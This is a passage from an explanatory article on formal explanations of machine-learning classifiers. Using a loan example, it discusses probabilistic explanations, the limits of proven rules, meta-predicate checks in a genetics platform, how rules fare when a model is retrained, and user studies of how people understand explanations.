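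For forests, Izza and colleagues estimated the probabilities by sampling. They guarantee, with a chosen confidence, that the precision is no more than a chosen tolerance below the threshold. They set the number of samples using Hoeffding's inequality, which gives about 18,400 per estimate for a tolerance of one percentage point at 95% confidence. For the neural networks, they used a threshold of 0.99 and a program that counts inputs approximately. Explanations for the digits 0 and 8 fell from 28.8 to 10.1 pixels, but took 345 seconds on average, compared with half a second for an exact explanation. Eleven of the 100 attempts timed out.

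### What the error rate hides

Izza and colleagues give equal weight to every point of the feature space, so a threshold of 0.95 doesn't mean the explanation is right for 95% of real applicants. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) allows any distribution in its definition. It also defines a global version, which averages the probability over all inputs.

The probabilities behind that average can differ widely between applicants. Suppose the lender reveals only income and debt. If both are favourable or both unfavourable, they determine the prediction, so the probability is 1. If only one is favourable, the decision depends on the history, so the probability is one half. The average over the eight inputs is 0.75, although for half of the applicants, both decisions are equally likely given their income and debt.

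Showing a short explanation with an exact one avoids some of these problems. If the deletion algorithm starts from an abductive explanation instead of all the features, the probabilistic explanation it finds is part of the exact one. The lender could then say that high income was enough for approval in 75% of cases, and that high income and low debt together made it certain.

### True of the model, wrong about the world

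A solver can prove rules about a network with random weights just as it can about a well-trained one. The proof shows how the network decides, but doesn't show that its decisions are good. For example, the lender's rule "high income and low debt, approve" is an exact description of the network's behavior even if a fifth of the past borrowers it covers defaulted.

Models can also rely on accidental patterns in their training data. If a lender's records come from years when a large local employer was doing well, the classifier may learn to approve that employer's staff. The rule "works for this employer, approve" could still be provable for that classifier after the employer goes bankrupt.

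Proven rules do make such faults easier to find. In the meningitis tree discussed earlier, removing the unnecessary conditions showed that a patient's age and zone were enough for a diagnosis. A doctor can object to that rule without knowing how the tree was built, and nobody can reply that the explanation misrepresents the tree.

A program can do part of this review if someone specifies which kinds of evidence are acceptable. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for AnFiSA, a platform for reviewing genetic variants. AnFiSA's rules form an ordered list. In one example, the list selects 55 of about 5.6 million variants, and the program can show which rule decided each case.

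Every condition has labels for its purpose, field of knowledge and biological scale, and for how the evidence was obtained. A *meta-predicate* is a requirement on these labels. If somebody replaces a measurement of a single variant with one of the whole gene but still claims to use evidence about the variant, the meta-predicate check fails before the rules process any data. Checking only the rules' logic wouldn't reveal this mistake. However, the meta-predicate check depends on correct labels and sensible requirements, and Bouzinier and colleagues demonstrated it on a benchmark, not in a clinic.

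They also discuss using their framework to constrain rules extracted from black-box models. But an acceptable rule doesn't show that the model uses only acceptable evidence. Suppose the lender's third feature is a favourable postcode instead of a long history. An applicant with all three favourable features could receive the explanation "high income and low debt", even though the postcode decides the outcome for everyone who has only one of those two features. A solver can check whether a model ever relies on the postcode by searching for two inputs that differ only in postcode and get different predictions. This search uses two copies of the model, like Wurm's check of monotonicity rules.

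### What happens to the rules when the model changes?

A proof applies to one version of a model. Suppose the lender retrains its classifier, and the only change is that the new version denies applicants with high income, high debt and a long history. The six proven rules from the previous section fare as follows:

| Rule for the old classifier | Status for the new classifier |
|---|---|
| High income and low debt, approve | Still true and minimal |
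| Low debt and long history, approve | Still true and minimal |
| High income and long history, approve | False |
| Low income and short history, deny | Still true and minimal |
| Low income and high debt, deny | True, but high debt is now enough |
| High debt and short history, deny | True, but high debt is now enough |

Only three of the six old minimal rules appear with the same wording among the new ones, but checking the old rules with a solver shows that five are still true. Comparing wording can therefore make rules seem less stable than they are. Explanations can change even when the model doesn't, if the deletion algorithm tests the features in a different order. Keeping the order fixed prevents this.

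Most of the experiments described so far report size, fidelity or accuracy, which don't show whether the rules stay the same between training runs. McTavish and colleagues counted decision trees for the Compas data and found that more than two thousand different functions came close to the best score. A small change in the records could therefore lead a learner to choose a different function, which could make some of the old rules false. Measuring how often this happens would require retraining the model repeatedly and testing each old rule on every new version.

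Rechecking a rule is often fast. At the speeds that Ignatiev and colleagues reported for most of their boosted trees, a lender could recheck a thousand rules in a few minutes. For larger models, rechecking a rule can be as hard as proving it the first time.

### Do people understand the rules?

People can misread a correct rule. A reader might infer from "high income and low debt, approve" that an applicant with high income and high debt will be denied. The rule doesn't cover that applicant, and the lender's original classifier approves them if their history is long.

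The way rules are displayed also affects how well people can use them. In 2011, Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables, decision trees and two kinds of written rules in an experiment with users. People answered more accurately, faster and more confidently with decision tables. A table, a tree and a list of rules can all represent the same classifier, so a proof about the classifier doesn't determine which one to show.

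*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports a larger study, with six experiments of 100 people each. Participants answered 10 to 12 questions and rated how easy the explanations were to follow. The analysis excluded people who failed the practice questions, which the paper acknowledges may have raised the accuracy rates. The results therefore describe people who could already do the task reasonably well, which may not be true of every loan applicant. Most participants were from the United States or Canada and most had a bachelor's degree, and the paper warns that the results may differ for other groups.

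The user tests described earlier had mixed results. Anchors helped people predict a model's behaviour, but GloVE's rules did not clearly beat a rival method's. Neither experiment tested abductive explanations, and no published user study appears to have done so.

The case for shorter formal explanations rests on general research about cognition. Izza and colleagues compare the length of their probabilistic explanations with psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, plus or minus two. An explanation with five features meets that standard, but a reader may still not know what the features mean or what the rule implies for other cases.

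A direct test could give one group the full path through a decision tree, another an abductive explanation, and a third a probabilistic explanation with its error rate. All three groups would then predict the model's decisions for new applicants, and could answer "can't tell from the explanation". Without that option, the experiment couldn't distinguish people who understand that the condition is sufficient from people who assume that applicants who don't meet it get the opposite decision.
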